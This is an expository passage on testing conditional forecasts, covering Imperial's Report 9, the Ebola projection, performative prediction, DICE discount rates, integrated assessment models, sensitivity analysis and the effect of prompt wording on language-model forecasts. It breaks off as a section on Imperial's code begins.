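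A transport department could fairly easily test whether a system underestimates or overestimates induced traffic. It could ask the system for traffic forecasts with and without a new lane, calculate the implied elasticity and compare it with the published range, as Rodier and colleagues did for Sacramento. If the elasticity on a congested road were close to zero, the department should not use the system to justify widening the road, however well it predicts traffic counts.

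The department could also record the system's no-build forecasts for all the roads it now plans. When a project runs late, it could compare the forecast with the traffic counted before the road opens. This would take years, and late projects are not a random sample, but it would test the no-build forecasts directly, which traffic counts on finished roads cannot do.

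## Forecasts that change what they predict

Drivers respond to a new road, but few read the traffic forecast behind it. Epidemic forecasts get far more attention. If people read that hospitals are about to overflow, many will stay home, the government may order the rest to do so, and the hospitals may then cope. A forecast can therefore miss badly because people believed it. But a modeller can also give this explanation for a forecast that was simply bad.

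It helps to separate three situations:

- **Unmet projection:** the stated condition never came about. "Without new measures, 1,000 people will need a hospital bed" remains untested if the government introduces measures, whatever its reasons.
- **Self-defeating forecast:** people act on the forecast and make it false. A warning of jams on Friday evening persuades so many drivers to leave on Saturday that Friday's roads are clear.
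- **Self-fulfilling forecast:** people act on the forecast and make it true. A rumour that a bank will run out of cash sends its customers to withdraw their money.

A condition that a projection assumes can fail to hold for reasons unrelated to the projection, so showing that a forecast was self-defeating requires evidence that people acted because of it.

### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020) projected the course of COVID-19 in Great Britain and the United States. It assumed that each early case would infect 2.4 other people on average and that 0.9 percent of infected people would die. If nobody took precautions, which the report described as unlikely, 81 percent of the British population would catch the disease and about 510,000 people would die, not counting extra deaths caused by full hospitals.

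| Strategy in Great Britain | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression | 8,700 to 98,000 over two years | From a quarter of capacity to about twice capacity |

Mitigation meant isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s away from others for a few months. Suppression meant distancing the whole population, with some combination of isolation, quarantine and school closures. The government would relax the distancing when the number of new intensive care patients was low and restore it when that number rose. With other assumptions about how easily the virus spreads, the range for suppression widened to 5,600 to 120,000 deaths.

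Ferguson and his co-authors called suppression "the only viable strategy at the current time". They were less sure that it would last, because no country had ever kept up such disruptive measures for so long.

The British government changed course the same day. BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020) linked the study to Prime Minister Boris Johnson's decision to close down social life. A mandatory lockdown followed on 23 March.

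But the policy probably changed because of new information about hospitals, not because of the figure of 510,000 deaths. Imperial College London's *NPIs summary* (2020), a set of tables dated 2 March, already contained a figure of 488,000. According to Ferguson and colleagues, the news in mid-March was that data from Italy and the UK had doubled the estimate of how many patients would need intensive care, and that the National Health Service had become more certain about how many beds it could add. Hospitals no longer looked able to cope under mitigation, so the comparison between mitigation and suppression mattered more than the projection for doing nothing.

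It is also hard to say how much Imperial influenced the decision. Ferguson (2023) told the public inquiry into the pandemic, in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, that he never had meetings or discussions with ministers. Another statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) points out that the government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, always had other sources of advice.

By the spring of 2022, two years after the report, more than 150,000 people in Britain had died of COVID-19. That toll neither refutes nor confirms the projection of 510,000, because people changed their behaviour almost at once. It would have been just as compatible with a projection of 300,000 or a million. The toll was also above the report's range for suppression, but the government never followed the report's rules for tightening and relaxing restrictions, and new variants spread more easily than the original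 virus.

Some critics have attacked a forecast that Report 9 did not make. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink* says Imperial expected the 510,000 deaths by mid-April 2020. The report projected that intensive care would run out of beds in April, but it put the peak in daily deaths about three months away.

### The 2014 Ebola projection

CDC modellers had been through a similar argument six years earlier. In September 2014, Martin Meltzer and colleagues published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, which projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. The two countries had reported about 19,000 by then.

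The paper also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if safe care, including safe burial, reached about 70 percent of patients by late December.

The timing makes it hard to establish that the larger number was a warning that worked, as people often describe it. President Obama announced that he was sending troops to build treatment centres on 16 September, a week before the CDC published its paper, although officials may have seen earlier results. In Liberia, cases began to fall before most of the new centres opened, at least partly because communities had changed how they buried the dead and cared for the sick. The projection's condition therefore didn't hold, but the projection itself was only part of the reason. A forecaster could also have expected some of the change in behaviour, since people rarely carry on as normal when their neighbours are dying.

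### Can such a projection fail?

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, call it a "slippery, defensive path" to explain every missed projection by the success of the lockdown. If modellers treat a high death toll as confirming the model and a low one as showing that the lockdown worked, no toll could ever be evidence against the model, so the toll can't be evidence for it either.

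One study they criticized, by Seth Flaxman and others at Imperial, estimated that government measures in 11 European countries had prevented about three million deaths by early May 2020. In Flaxman's model, transmission could change only when a government introduced a measure, so the model attributed the effects of any precautions people had already taken on their own to government measures.

Ioannidis and his co-authors also list predictions whose errors are harder to attribute to lockdowns. In early May 2020, an internal US government document projected 3,000 deaths a day by 1 June. The actual number was 731, even though many states loosened restrictions during May. Their Georgia example is weaker. They say a hospital's model predicted 23,000 deaths within a month of the state's reopening, but 896 people died. However, the announcement they quote says that lifting restrictions "over the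 next month" could result in 23,000 deaths, and doesn't clearly say by when.

*Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* gives the modellers' reply. The largest predicted death tolls were explicitly calculated for a world without interventions, and a dire prediction can itself reduce the number of cases by making people more careful. The paper accepts that modellers could be asked to state that the worst case will never occur.

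That reply is fair to Report 9, which said almost the same thing, but it doesn't explain how anyone could find out if the projection of 510,000 deaths was wrong. The best way is to test the parts of the calculation separately. In the summer of 2020, Helen Ward and colleagues at Imperial used antibody tests to estimate how many people in England had been infected, and concluded that about 0.9 percent of them had died, the same share that Report 9 assumed. This supported that part of the projection, but the result could have gone against it. If they had found 0.1 percent, the projection would have shrunk to fewer than 60,000 deaths.

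The assumption that people would not change their behaviour was much less accurate. According to Communications of the ACM, critics claimed that the Imperial model predicted far more deaths in Sweden than the country had. Sweden's restrictions were light, so it was a closer test than Britain of what happens when a government does little. But many Swedes kept their distance without an order, so the comparison is better evidence about this assumption than about the virus. The assumption matters for policy because a lockdown prevents fewer deaths if people would have stayed at home anyway.

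### Scoring the scenario before the projection

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub found a more systematic way to test conditional projections. Starting in December 2020, it asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead under shared scenarios. A typical round had four scenarios, which combined, for example, two levels of vaccination with two assumptions about a new variant.

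Emily Howerton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, first compared each scenario's assumptions with what had happened, then scored the projections over the period when those assumptions were close to reality. On average the scenarios stayed close for 22 weeks, until a variant arrived that nobody had anticipated. During those weeks the hub's ensemble was more reliable than any single team's projections, and its intervals contained the outcome about as often as they should.

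Checking a scenario's assumptions before looking at the death toll answers much of the critics' complaint, because a modeller who looks at the deaths first can nearly always find a broken assumption to blame. Howerton and colleagues could check assumptions about vaccination against vaccination records, and assumptions about variants against genetic sequencing. If a scenario assumed that 70 percent of adults would be vaccinated and 71 percent were, the modellers can't blame the vaccination rate for a bad projection of deaths.

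This method can't test the forecast of 510,000 deaths, because the condition that forecast assumed stopped holding within days. It also scores only scenarios that came close to happening, so it can't check an estimate of what a vaccination campaign achieved, which depends on what would have happened without the campaign.

### The Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

The problem came up again in November 2025, when the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported on the government's decisions. Its announcement, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, said modelling "shows" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the real one, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The full report's executive summary said modelling had "established" this.

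The estimate came from Ferguson's evidence and a 2021 paper by Edward Knock and colleagues. Knock's team fitted a model to English data on cases, hospital admissions and deaths, then reran it with earlier restrictions. In some ways this is a firmer basis than Report 9 had, because the modellers knew how the real epidemic had gone. Even so, their 95 percent interval for deaths avoided ran from about 10,000 to 33,000.

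The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation objected in February 2026, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that the word "established" overstated the certainty of the result and that the 23,000 figure did not describe the decision the Inquiry was discussing. Britain had introduced voluntary measures on 16 March and the lockdown on 23 March. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved both a week earlier.

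An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day before any measures and 0.05 a day under voluntary ones, then shrink at 0.05 a day under lockdown. Introducing both sets of measures a week earlier cuts total infections by 75 percent. Starting the lockdown on 16 March, with no voluntary measures before it, cuts them by only 40 percent. The Inquiry's figure therefore probably overstates what a lockdown on 16 March would have achieved by itself.

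In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary, Connah, accepted that "established" was too definitive and noted that the main report says an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. On the regulator's other point, Connah replied that Knock's paper had not made its assumption clear and that the Inquiry's conclusion rested on all the evidence it had heard. This reply defends the conclusion about timing fairly well, but not the number. Infections were growing fast in mid-March, so almost any model would show that earlier action meant fewer deaths that spring.

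Other critics went further. In *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026), Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. UnHerd (2025) complains that the Inquiry ignored peer-reviewed studies of whether lockdowns reduced deaths.

The estimate also covers only the period up to 1 July 2020. Report 9 had warned that, without a vaccine, countries that suppressed the first wave more successfully would have a larger second one, because fewer people would have become immune. Some of the 23,000 might therefore have died the following winter. Vaccination began in December, so many would probably have survived, but the first-wave figure can't show how many.

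### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers have a general theory of forecasts that affect their own outcomes. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction "performative" if acting on it changes the thing predicted. They ask what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data that its earlier predictions have influenced.

Suppose a health agency forecasts next month's hospital admissions, and people become more careful the higher the forecast is:

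admissions = 100 − 0.5 × forecast

With no forecast, there would be 100 admissions. If the agency forecasts 100, only 50 people are admitted. The developers retrain the model on that result and it forecasts 50. People relax, and 75 are admitted. The next forecast is 75, which leads to 62.5 admissions, and a forecast of 62.5 leads to 68.75. Each error is half the size of the last and in the opposite direction, so the forecasts settle where forecast and outcome agree:

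f = 100 − 0.5f, so f = 100/1.5 = 66.7

Perdomo and colleagues call such a point "stable" because retraining no longer changes the model. They prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved. In this example, the reaction strength must be below 1. At a strength of 1 instead of 0.5, the forecasts swing between 100 and 0 forever.

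The stable forecast is perfectly accurate, but that doesn't make 66.7 admissions a good result. The number depends only on how strongly people react, not on how much harm an admission does or how burdensome precautions are. A forecast of 100 would be badly wrong but would keep 16.7 more people out of hospital. An agency that picks its forecasting system by accuracy alone will choose the one that leads to more admissions.

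The agency should not exaggerate its forecast. If people notice and react half as strongly, a forecast of 100 produces 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 75 admissions, which is more than the honest forecast produced when people trusted it. The agency would do better to publish projections, such as 100 admissions if nobody changes their behaviour and 50 if people see half as many others. Officials can then choose a response by weighing its drawbacks, instead of leaving it to the public's reaction to one number.

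Self-fulfilling forecasts cause the opposite problem, because they can make a bad forecaster look good. Suppose an education ministry funds a rural school according to its forecast of pupil numbers, and families move away when the school loses teachers:

pupils = 10 + 0.9 × forecast

A forecast of 100 is exactly right. A forecast of 50 leads to 55 pupils, an error of only 10 percent of the forecast, so both forecasts would look good in a table of errors. Yet the school loses almost half its pupils because of the second one. Retraining would correct the mistake slowly, and after ten rounds the forecast would still be only 83.

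### AI systems that simulate the public

Some AI systems built in 2026 try to include people's reactions. Mao, Li and colleagues describe one in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026). They started with diaries in which people in France had listed their daily contacts before the pandemic. For each week of the epidemic, they used a language model to determine which contacts people would keep, given the restrictions and case numbers. They then fed the remaining contacts into an ordinary epidemic model.

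With three language models, average daily contacts fell from 12.7 to between 3.2 and 3.7 during the first lockdown. An estimate from data on people's movements was 3.4.

The team then made four-week forecasts of hospital admissions from 13 dates in autumn 2020. The new system's mean weighted interval score was 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the same epidemic model using movement data (lower is better). The new system scored better on 11 of the 13 dates. Its largest errors came in October, just before France's second lockdown, when it forecast too many admissions. Those forecasts were based on the restrictions then in force, and the restrictions changed after the forecasts were made. Nobody can judge Report 9 by the death toll for the same reason.

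Mao and colleagues dealt with this much as the Scenario Modeling Hub did. They gave the system the restrictions that France actually adopted, withheld the later hospital data, and found that it reproduced the course of the epidemic. This is a real test of a conditional projection, and a better one than most such systems have had. But information about the outcome may have leaked into the test. The language models, which include GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were released years after 2020, and their training text probably describes how the French behaved in lockdown. The system's projections for lockdowns that France did not impose cannot be checked against actual outcomes.

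Other systems recommend policies. In *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes measures, a second model trained on past epidemics predicts their effects, and the language model revises its proposals. When compared with real COVID-19 and influenza data, the second model predicted the height of epidemic peaks better than competing models did. The headline result is a cut in hospital admissions of up to 59 percent, and about 16 percent on average across six language models. These cuts occurred only in simulation, because nobody carried out the policies.

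The real cuts will probably be smaller, for two reasons. Governments usually tighten restrictions when hospitals are filling up, so a model trained on past records can fail to separate the effect of a measure from the reason for it, as can happen with widened roads. Also, a system that searches many policies for the best predicted result will tend to pick those whose benefits the model overestimates, much as roads chosen for having the highest forecasts tend to get less traffic than predicted.

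Shi and colleagues, whose language-model agents reschedule travel between American states, say they "validate" their system with real data from 2020. They used the data to set up the simulation, but their evidence for the policies is again a comparison of simulated infections and deaths. In a five-state version, the agents' schedule beat two useful controls, a random schedule and one based on experts' rules of thumb, and led to 26 percent fewer infections than the real policies. Each infected person still infected more than one other on average, so the epidemic kept growing.

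In the simulation Shi and colleagues describe, the agents' decisions affect only travel. In reality, a state with fewer infections might have reopened its bars sooner, and its residents might have worried less, which would have offset some of the reduction in infections. Mao's system could represent that reaction, since its simulated public responds to case numbers. But none of the three systems, as their developers describe them, includes people who read the system's own forecast.

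A health ministry could test how people react to forecasts. It could publish local forecasts of flu admissions in a random half of its districts and keep the forecasts for the other half on file, unpublished. If admissions then fell further below forecast in the districts with published forecasts, the ministry could estimate how strongly people respond. It could also measure the system's accuracy on the unpublished forecasts, since people could not have reacted to them.

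## Assumptions that decide the result

A health ministry could run that experiment because flu returns every winter, but nobody can run one on the cost of warming a century from now. Any estimate of that cost therefore depends heavily on the modellers' assumptions. In small cost-benefit models such as DICE, the damage function and the discount rate matter most.

### How DICE values a distant loss

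William Nordhaus, the economist who built DICE, gave its 2016 version this damage function:

share of world output lost = 0.00236 × T²

where T is the warming in degrees Celsius since pre-industrial times. Nordhaus chose the squared form and set the coefficient from published damage estimates, adding a quarter for harms that they left out. Most of those estimates concern warming of about 3 degrees or less, so the curve beyond that point is largely a guess. In 2012 another economist, Martin Weitzman, proposed a function with an extra term that grows much faster.

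| Warming | Output lost, DICE 2016 | Output lost, Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 8.5% | 50% |

The two functions nearly agree at 2 degrees, which the world has not yet reached. Records of past damage therefore can't show which is right, just as early case counts couldn't distinguish the five-day epidemic model from the ten-day one.

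Economists usually derive the discount rate from a rule named after Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is the rate at which people's welfare counts for less simply because they live later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

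Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government set ρ at 0.1 percent, η at 1 and g at 1.3 percent, which gives a rate of 1.4 percent. Nordhaus preferred a ρ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2. With growth of 1.4 percent, those values give 4.3 percent, although the rate in DICE varies over time. Suppose warming will cause a loss of $1 trillion in 100 years. Its value today is

- at 1.4 percent: $1 trillion / 1.014^100 = $249 billion
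- at 4.3 percent: $1 trillion / 1.043^100 = $15 billion

A $100 billion programme that prevented the loss would be a bargain at the first rate and a waste at the second.

This explains most of the dispute between the two economists. Stern called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus wanted cuts that started small and grew. When Nordhaus ran DICE with Stern's ρ and η, the recommended carbon price for 2015 rose about tenfold. When he kept Stern's ρ but raised η to 3, the price returned to roughly its original level.

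Stern chose a low ρ because he held that a person's suffering matters equally whenever they are born. His 0.1 percent allows only for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus replied that the discount rate should match the returns people earn on investments. If capital earns 4.3 percent, a government could invest $15 billion today and give the victims $1 trillion in a century, which would serve them better than spending $249 billion on prevention. But that works only if governments keep the fund for 100 years, and money may not make up for deaths. Stern's values are also open to objection, because they imply that people today should save far more than any society does.

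More data can't settle an ethical disagreement, though the range of opinion may be narrower than the dispute suggests. In a survey that Moritz Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, more than three-quarters of the experts could accept a discount rate of 2 percent. At that rate, the trillion-dollar loss is worth $138 billion today.

### Outputs that restate inputs

In 1981 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna, published a global energy study that had taken seven years and involved more than 140 scientists. It projected a large role for nuclear power from fast breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. Three years later, Bill Keepin and Brian Wynne analysed the study's models in Nature and found that the energy supply pathways the models produced were nearly the same as the assumptions put into them, and that those assumptions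 were based on informal guesswork. They also found that small changes in the assumed costs produced a very different mix of energy.

Both faults can easily arise in a model that finds the cheapest mix of power sources. Suppose a country needs 100 units of electricity. The modeller assumes that nuclear power costs $50 a unit and coal $52, and that neither can supply more than 60 units. The cheapest mix is then 60 units of nuclear power and 40 of coal, but the 60 is just the limit the modeller set. If nuclear power costs 5 percent more, the cheapest mix is 60 units of coal and 40 of nuclear.

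Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, rejected the criticism. One can defend such a model as a way to check that experts' separate guesses about costs, limits and demand are consistent, a use close to what Hodges calls bookkeeping. But then the case for breeder reactors is only as good as those guesses, and running the model adds no evidence that they are right.

### Carbon removal and solar power

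One of today's process-based integrated assessment models (IAMs) descends from MESSAGE, IIASA's supply model, and critics have made similar complaints about the whole group. *A Review of Criticisms of Integrated Assessment Models and Proposed Approaches* (2019) includes the complaint that readers often can't tell which results a model produced and which the modellers entered as inputs.

The best-known criticism concerns carbon removal. Carbon Brief found that every standard pathway to 1.5 or 2 degrees in the modellers' shared database removed carbon dioxide from the air. The 1.5-degree pathways removed between 400 and 1,600 billion tonnes by 2100, equal to 10 to 40 years of emissions at the 2017 rate. Most of this came from growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, a method largely unproven at that scale. In some pathways, the crops covered up to five times the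 area of India.

The discount rate helps determine whether a climate model's cheapest pathway cuts emissions now or removes them later. Under a cap on total emissions, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide 70 years from now allows another tonne to be emitted today. Suppose that removal will cost $300 and avoiding the emission today costs $50. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the $300 counts as about $10 today, so the cheapest pathway emits now and removes later. At 1.4 percent, it counts as about $113, so the cheapest pathway cuts emissions now.

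Modellers can fairly answer that decades of rising emissions have left few alternatives. Pathways without large-scale carbon removal tend to need global emissions to fall almost to zero within about a decade. That may be a good reason to expect some removal, but it doesn't show that removal on this scale is possible.

The complaint about solar power is easier to check. One set of published inputs, based on a 2008 analysis, put the cost of large solar plants in 2020 at $3,500 a kilowatt. By 2019, the typical cost was closer to $1,000, according to the review. When modellers updated the costs, solar power played a far greater role in the results. Carbon Brief also describes a 2018 comparison in which 39 experts ranked solar first among the likely sources of electricity in 2050 under a 2-degree limit. It ranked fifth in the models.

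In some models, the cost of solar power fell as countries built more of it, but most models did not include this effect. Three models had more renewable energy with no climate policy than two others had in their pathways for limiting warming to 2°C. A government that consulted only one model could therefore have received a result that depended more on the model's cost assumptions than on the government's policy.

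The modellers point to their published documentation and to studies comparing how their models respond. The review accepts that they have become more open but says they still seldom test in depth which inputs drive their results.

### Pindyck's case against cost-benefit models

The economist Robert Pindyck went further in 2013 and called the models that estimate the social cost of carbon "close to useless" for policy analysis. The argument runs roughly as follows:

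1. Economists disagree about ρ and η, and the social cost of carbon depends heavily on both.
2. Nobody knows exactly how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, and very high values remain possible.
3. Damage functions have no firm basis in theory or data, especially for large amounts of warming.
4. The strongest reason to cut emissions is the risk of catastrophe, about which the models reveal almost nothing.
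5. A modeller can therefore get almost any result by choosing the inputs.
6. Equations and computer output make that result look like scientific knowledge, which misleads the people who use it.

The first premise is clearly right, since raising the discount rate from 1.4 to 4.3 percent cuts the value of the distant loss by a factor of 17. The third was also right in 2013. Economists have since measured how temperature affects output in many countries, though a journal has retracted one prominent estimate that central banks had used, and none of the measurements cover a world 3 degrees warmer. Step five goes a little too far, because some inputs are much harder to defend than others. For example, a modeller who wants a carbon price near zero may need a discount rate that few experts would accept.

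Whether step six holds depends on how officials present the results. In 2010 the US government averaged the results of DICE, FUND and PAGE and published values of about $5 a tonne at a discount rate of 5 percent, $21 at 3 percent and $35 at 2.5 percent. Readers who saw only the central figure of $21 could not tell how much the discount rate mattered, as they could have from all three. None of the averages showed how much the damage functions mattered.

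Defenders of the models say that explicit assumptions are better than hidden ones. A government has to decide on a rule even without a good estimate, and if it ignores the harm from carbon dioxide, it treats that harm as zero. Critics can also replace an assumption that is written down, as Nordhaus did with Stern's discount rate. Pindyck would rather ask experts directly how likely a catastrophic loss is and what it would take to avoid one. That is simpler and more candid, but critics can't replace a single assumption within an expert's answer.

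This defence is persuasive for the discount rate, which every user can see. It is weaker for the omission of catastrophe, because users can't correct for something they don't know is missing.

### Testing all the inputs at once

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time. With Stern's settings, the trillion-dollar loss is worth $249 billion today. Raising ρ alone to 1.5 percent cuts that to $63 billion, and raising η alone to 2 cuts it to $70 billion. Those reductions, $186 billion and $179 billion, total more than the original $249 billion, so they can't both apply in full. Raising both inputs together gives $18 billion. The effect of each input depends on the value of the other. Statisticians call this an interaction, and testing inputs one at a time doesn't reveal it.

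Tests that vary one input at a time also leave most combinations of inputs untried. Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni pointed out in 2010 that, with ten inputs, all the combinations these tests cover lie inside a ball that fills 0.25 percent of the space of possible values.

A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together over their plausible ranges. Modellers often report the results as Sobol indices, which give the share of the output's variance that each input explains. If the output is x + 2y, and x and y vary independently by the same amount, then y contributes four times as much variance as x, so y's index is 80 percent and x's is 20 percent. A "total" index also counts an input's interactions with other inputs, as *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) explains. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026),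 the method works only if the inputs are independent and the output is a single number, such as total deaths.

In 2020 Peter Coveney of University College London led a global analysis of CovidSim, the Imperial College model behind Report 9. The Royal Society commissioned the analysis, according to the University of Amsterdam (2020). CovidSim had 940 inputs, many of which had no role in a COVID-19 simulation. Coveney's team examined 60 of them, with advice from Imperial's modellers, and found that 19 influenced the results most. The team then ran the model 6,000 times, varying those 19 inputs under two versions of the suppression strategy.

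Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in one version and two-thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before infected people isolated. Both the five-day and the ten-day epidemic models left out the first of these.

In the stricter version, an average spread of 20 percent in the inputs became a spread of 61 percent in the number of deaths. Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths for that version. The new runs averaged almost double that, with a small chance of a toll five or six times higher.

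These results are a good reason not to rely on a single figure of 8,700. They are weaker evidence against the advice to suppress the virus, because even six times that figure is far below the 250,000 deaths that Report 9 projected for mitigation. Coveney's team didn't vary the inputs for mitigation, so they didn't test that comparison directly. The ranges they produced also fit the real death toll poorly, so the choice of scenario and the structure of the model mattered as well as uncertainty about the 19 inputs.

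### What sensitivity auditing adds

The results of a sensitivity analysis depend on the ranges analysts choose for the inputs. Coveney's team let contacts within households vary by up to 20 percent from the default value and acknowledged that they could equally have chosen 15 percent. Such choices can change the ranking of the inputs. For example, if a model's output is x + 2y and both inputs have the same range, y matters more, but halving the range of y makes the two equally important.

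Saltelli and several colleagues proposed "sensitivity auditing" in 2013 to examine choices like these. An auditor asks who wanted the model and why, whether it answers the right question, and whether it relies on assumptions that nobody wrote down. The auditor also checks whether the modellers have understated the uncertainty, which makes a policy look safe, or exaggerated it, which can help an industry delay regulation. The modellers still carry out a global sensitivity analysis as part of this wider examination.

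Stern answered critics of his review with a sensitivity analysis that seemed to support his original conclusion. Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres examined the review in 2010 and concluded that the estimates varied so widely that neither Stern nor Nordhaus could prove their case with this kind of calculation.

An audit can be unfair, because a determined opponent can find an unstated assumption in any model. It is more useful when the auditor also shows that replacing that assumption with another reasonable one would change the decision.

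### What an AI system predicts and when officials act

One of the most important assumptions in an AI system is the choice of what to predict. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future health spending as a proxy for medical need. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same predicted spending. Researchers calculated in 2019 that a closer measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

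The system could have predicted spending perfectly and still had this fault. A sensitivity analysis would have shown which parts of a patient's record affected the score, but not that spending was the wrong target. An auditor could have found the problem by asking whether spending was the right thing to predict. Health agencies must also choose what to forecast in an epidemic. If people stop taking tests, a forecast may correctly show reported cases falling while infections continue to rise.

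Officials must also choose a threshold for action. Suppose an extra ward costs $2 million to open and would prevent $20 million of harm if the hospital ran out of beds. Opening it is worthwhile if the chance of running out is above 2/20, or 10 percent. An official who waits until the chance reaches 50 percent in effect values the harm at $4 million. If the forecast is 30 percent, the two thresholds lead to opposite decisions, and a more accurate forecast wouldn't show which threshold is right.

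### How far wording moves a forecast

A language model's forecast may depend on how the official phrases the question, a problem that travel models don't have because they take no prompt. Wording seems to have little effect on average accuracy. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, now outdated, using 100 questions about events in late 2024. The best prompt improved the Brier score by 0.014 compared with a plain request, a difference that could easily have been luck. Two prompts made the score clearly worse, by about 0.03. One of them told the model to use Bayesian reasoning, the formal method for updating probabilities on new evidence.

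A stable average score can hide large changes in individual forecasts. If half of a set of events happen, a model that gives every event 40 percent gets the same Brier score as one that gives every event 60 percent. The prompt also affected how far the models' forecasts were from 50 percent, with the average distance ranging from 12 to 20 percentage points.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether newer models give probabilities that are consistent with each other. Suppose a new variant has a 30 percent chance of arriving, and hospitals have a 60 percent chance of overflowing if it arrives and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of overflow must be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25 percent. Potash gave seven models made-up problems of this type, asked for each probability in a separate conversation, and compared each model's direct answer for the overall probability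 with the one calculated from its other answers.

Potash then asked some of the questions in three wordings. The gap between the two answers varied least for GPT-6.1 Sol and most for Claude Haiku 5.5, with standard deviations equivalent to about 4 and 15 percentage points for probabilities near 50 percent. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. The models were almost perfectly consistent on simple calculations that stated every number. They were less consistent on claims that required several linked parts to be true, in some cases even with every number stated. Some of the largest gaps appeared when the evidence for such a claim also used words like "usually", as the evidence for a real forecast often does.

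Irrelevant remarks can also make forecasts less consistent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models for the chances that a stock's next return would fall in various ranges. One model gave 40 percent to one range, 38 percent to the next and 82 percent to the two combined. They measured this inconsistency as the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the profit was normally about 0.2 percent of the amount staked. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" increased it significantly, and the most disruptive remarks raised it about tenfold. Repeating the original question would seldom have exposed the inconsistency, because 95 percent of the answers were identical in all five runs. Asking about all the ranges in one prompt almost eliminated the inconsistency.

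How officials describe a risk may matter more than stray remarks. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that seven models gave different advice when the same odds were described as possible losses instead of possible gains. The shift was about five times as large when the chance of a good outcome was 20 percent as when it was 80 percent.

Some systems depend much less on wording. In *KairosAgent* (2026), a language model describes the pattern in a data series, and a separate forecaster uses the description. Paraphrasing the descriptions changed mean squared errors of 0.43 and 0.58 by at most 0.002. Forecasting code that an AI system wrote depends on wording even less, because an official can run it without writing a prompt.

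A health ministry could treat the wording of its question as one more uncertain input. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the variation in models' test results into the effects of question difficulty, wording and differences between runs. The last two also apply to a single forecast. The ministry could ask for the chance of running out of beds in ten wordings, several times each. It could also repeat the test with and without recent news, since adding news sometimes makes forecasts worse, according to *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025). If the average forecast ranged from 6 to 14 percent across the wordings, and the ministry's threshold for opening a ward was 10 percent, the wording would decide whether the ward opened.

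Such checks are especially useful for distant events because they can be run before the outcome is known. In all seven of Potash's models, less consistent answers also tended to be less accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) found a similar link in real forecasts, but adjusting the forecasts to be more consistent didn't make them more accurate.

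A model can also give the same answer however a question is worded because it always makes the same hidden assumption. If an official asks whether a climate rule is worth its cost, any answer that weighs future harm against present spending depends on a discount rate, even if the answer doesn't state one. The official can specify a rate in the prompt, then change it and see whether the recommendation changes.

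## Repeatable code and independent review

An official who changes a model's inputs can see how much the answer changes, but not whether the program works as described. To check that, someone has to examine the program itself, preferably someone who didn't write it. People use "review" to mean at least four different checks.

| Check | What the checker does | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
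| Rerun | Runs the authors' own code on their own data | Bugs, bad inputs and bad assumptions, all of which the rerun repeats |
| Independent rebuild | Writes a new program from the published description | Assumptions that both programs share |
| Expert review | Judges the data, assumptions and method | Faults in code or files that the experts don't open |
| Audit | Uses legal powers to demand records, code and interviews | Anything outside the auditors' brief or expertise |

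In the spring of 2020, the code for the Imperial College model behind Report 9 became a political issue. The case shows how much rerunning a model can establish.

### The charges against Imperial's code

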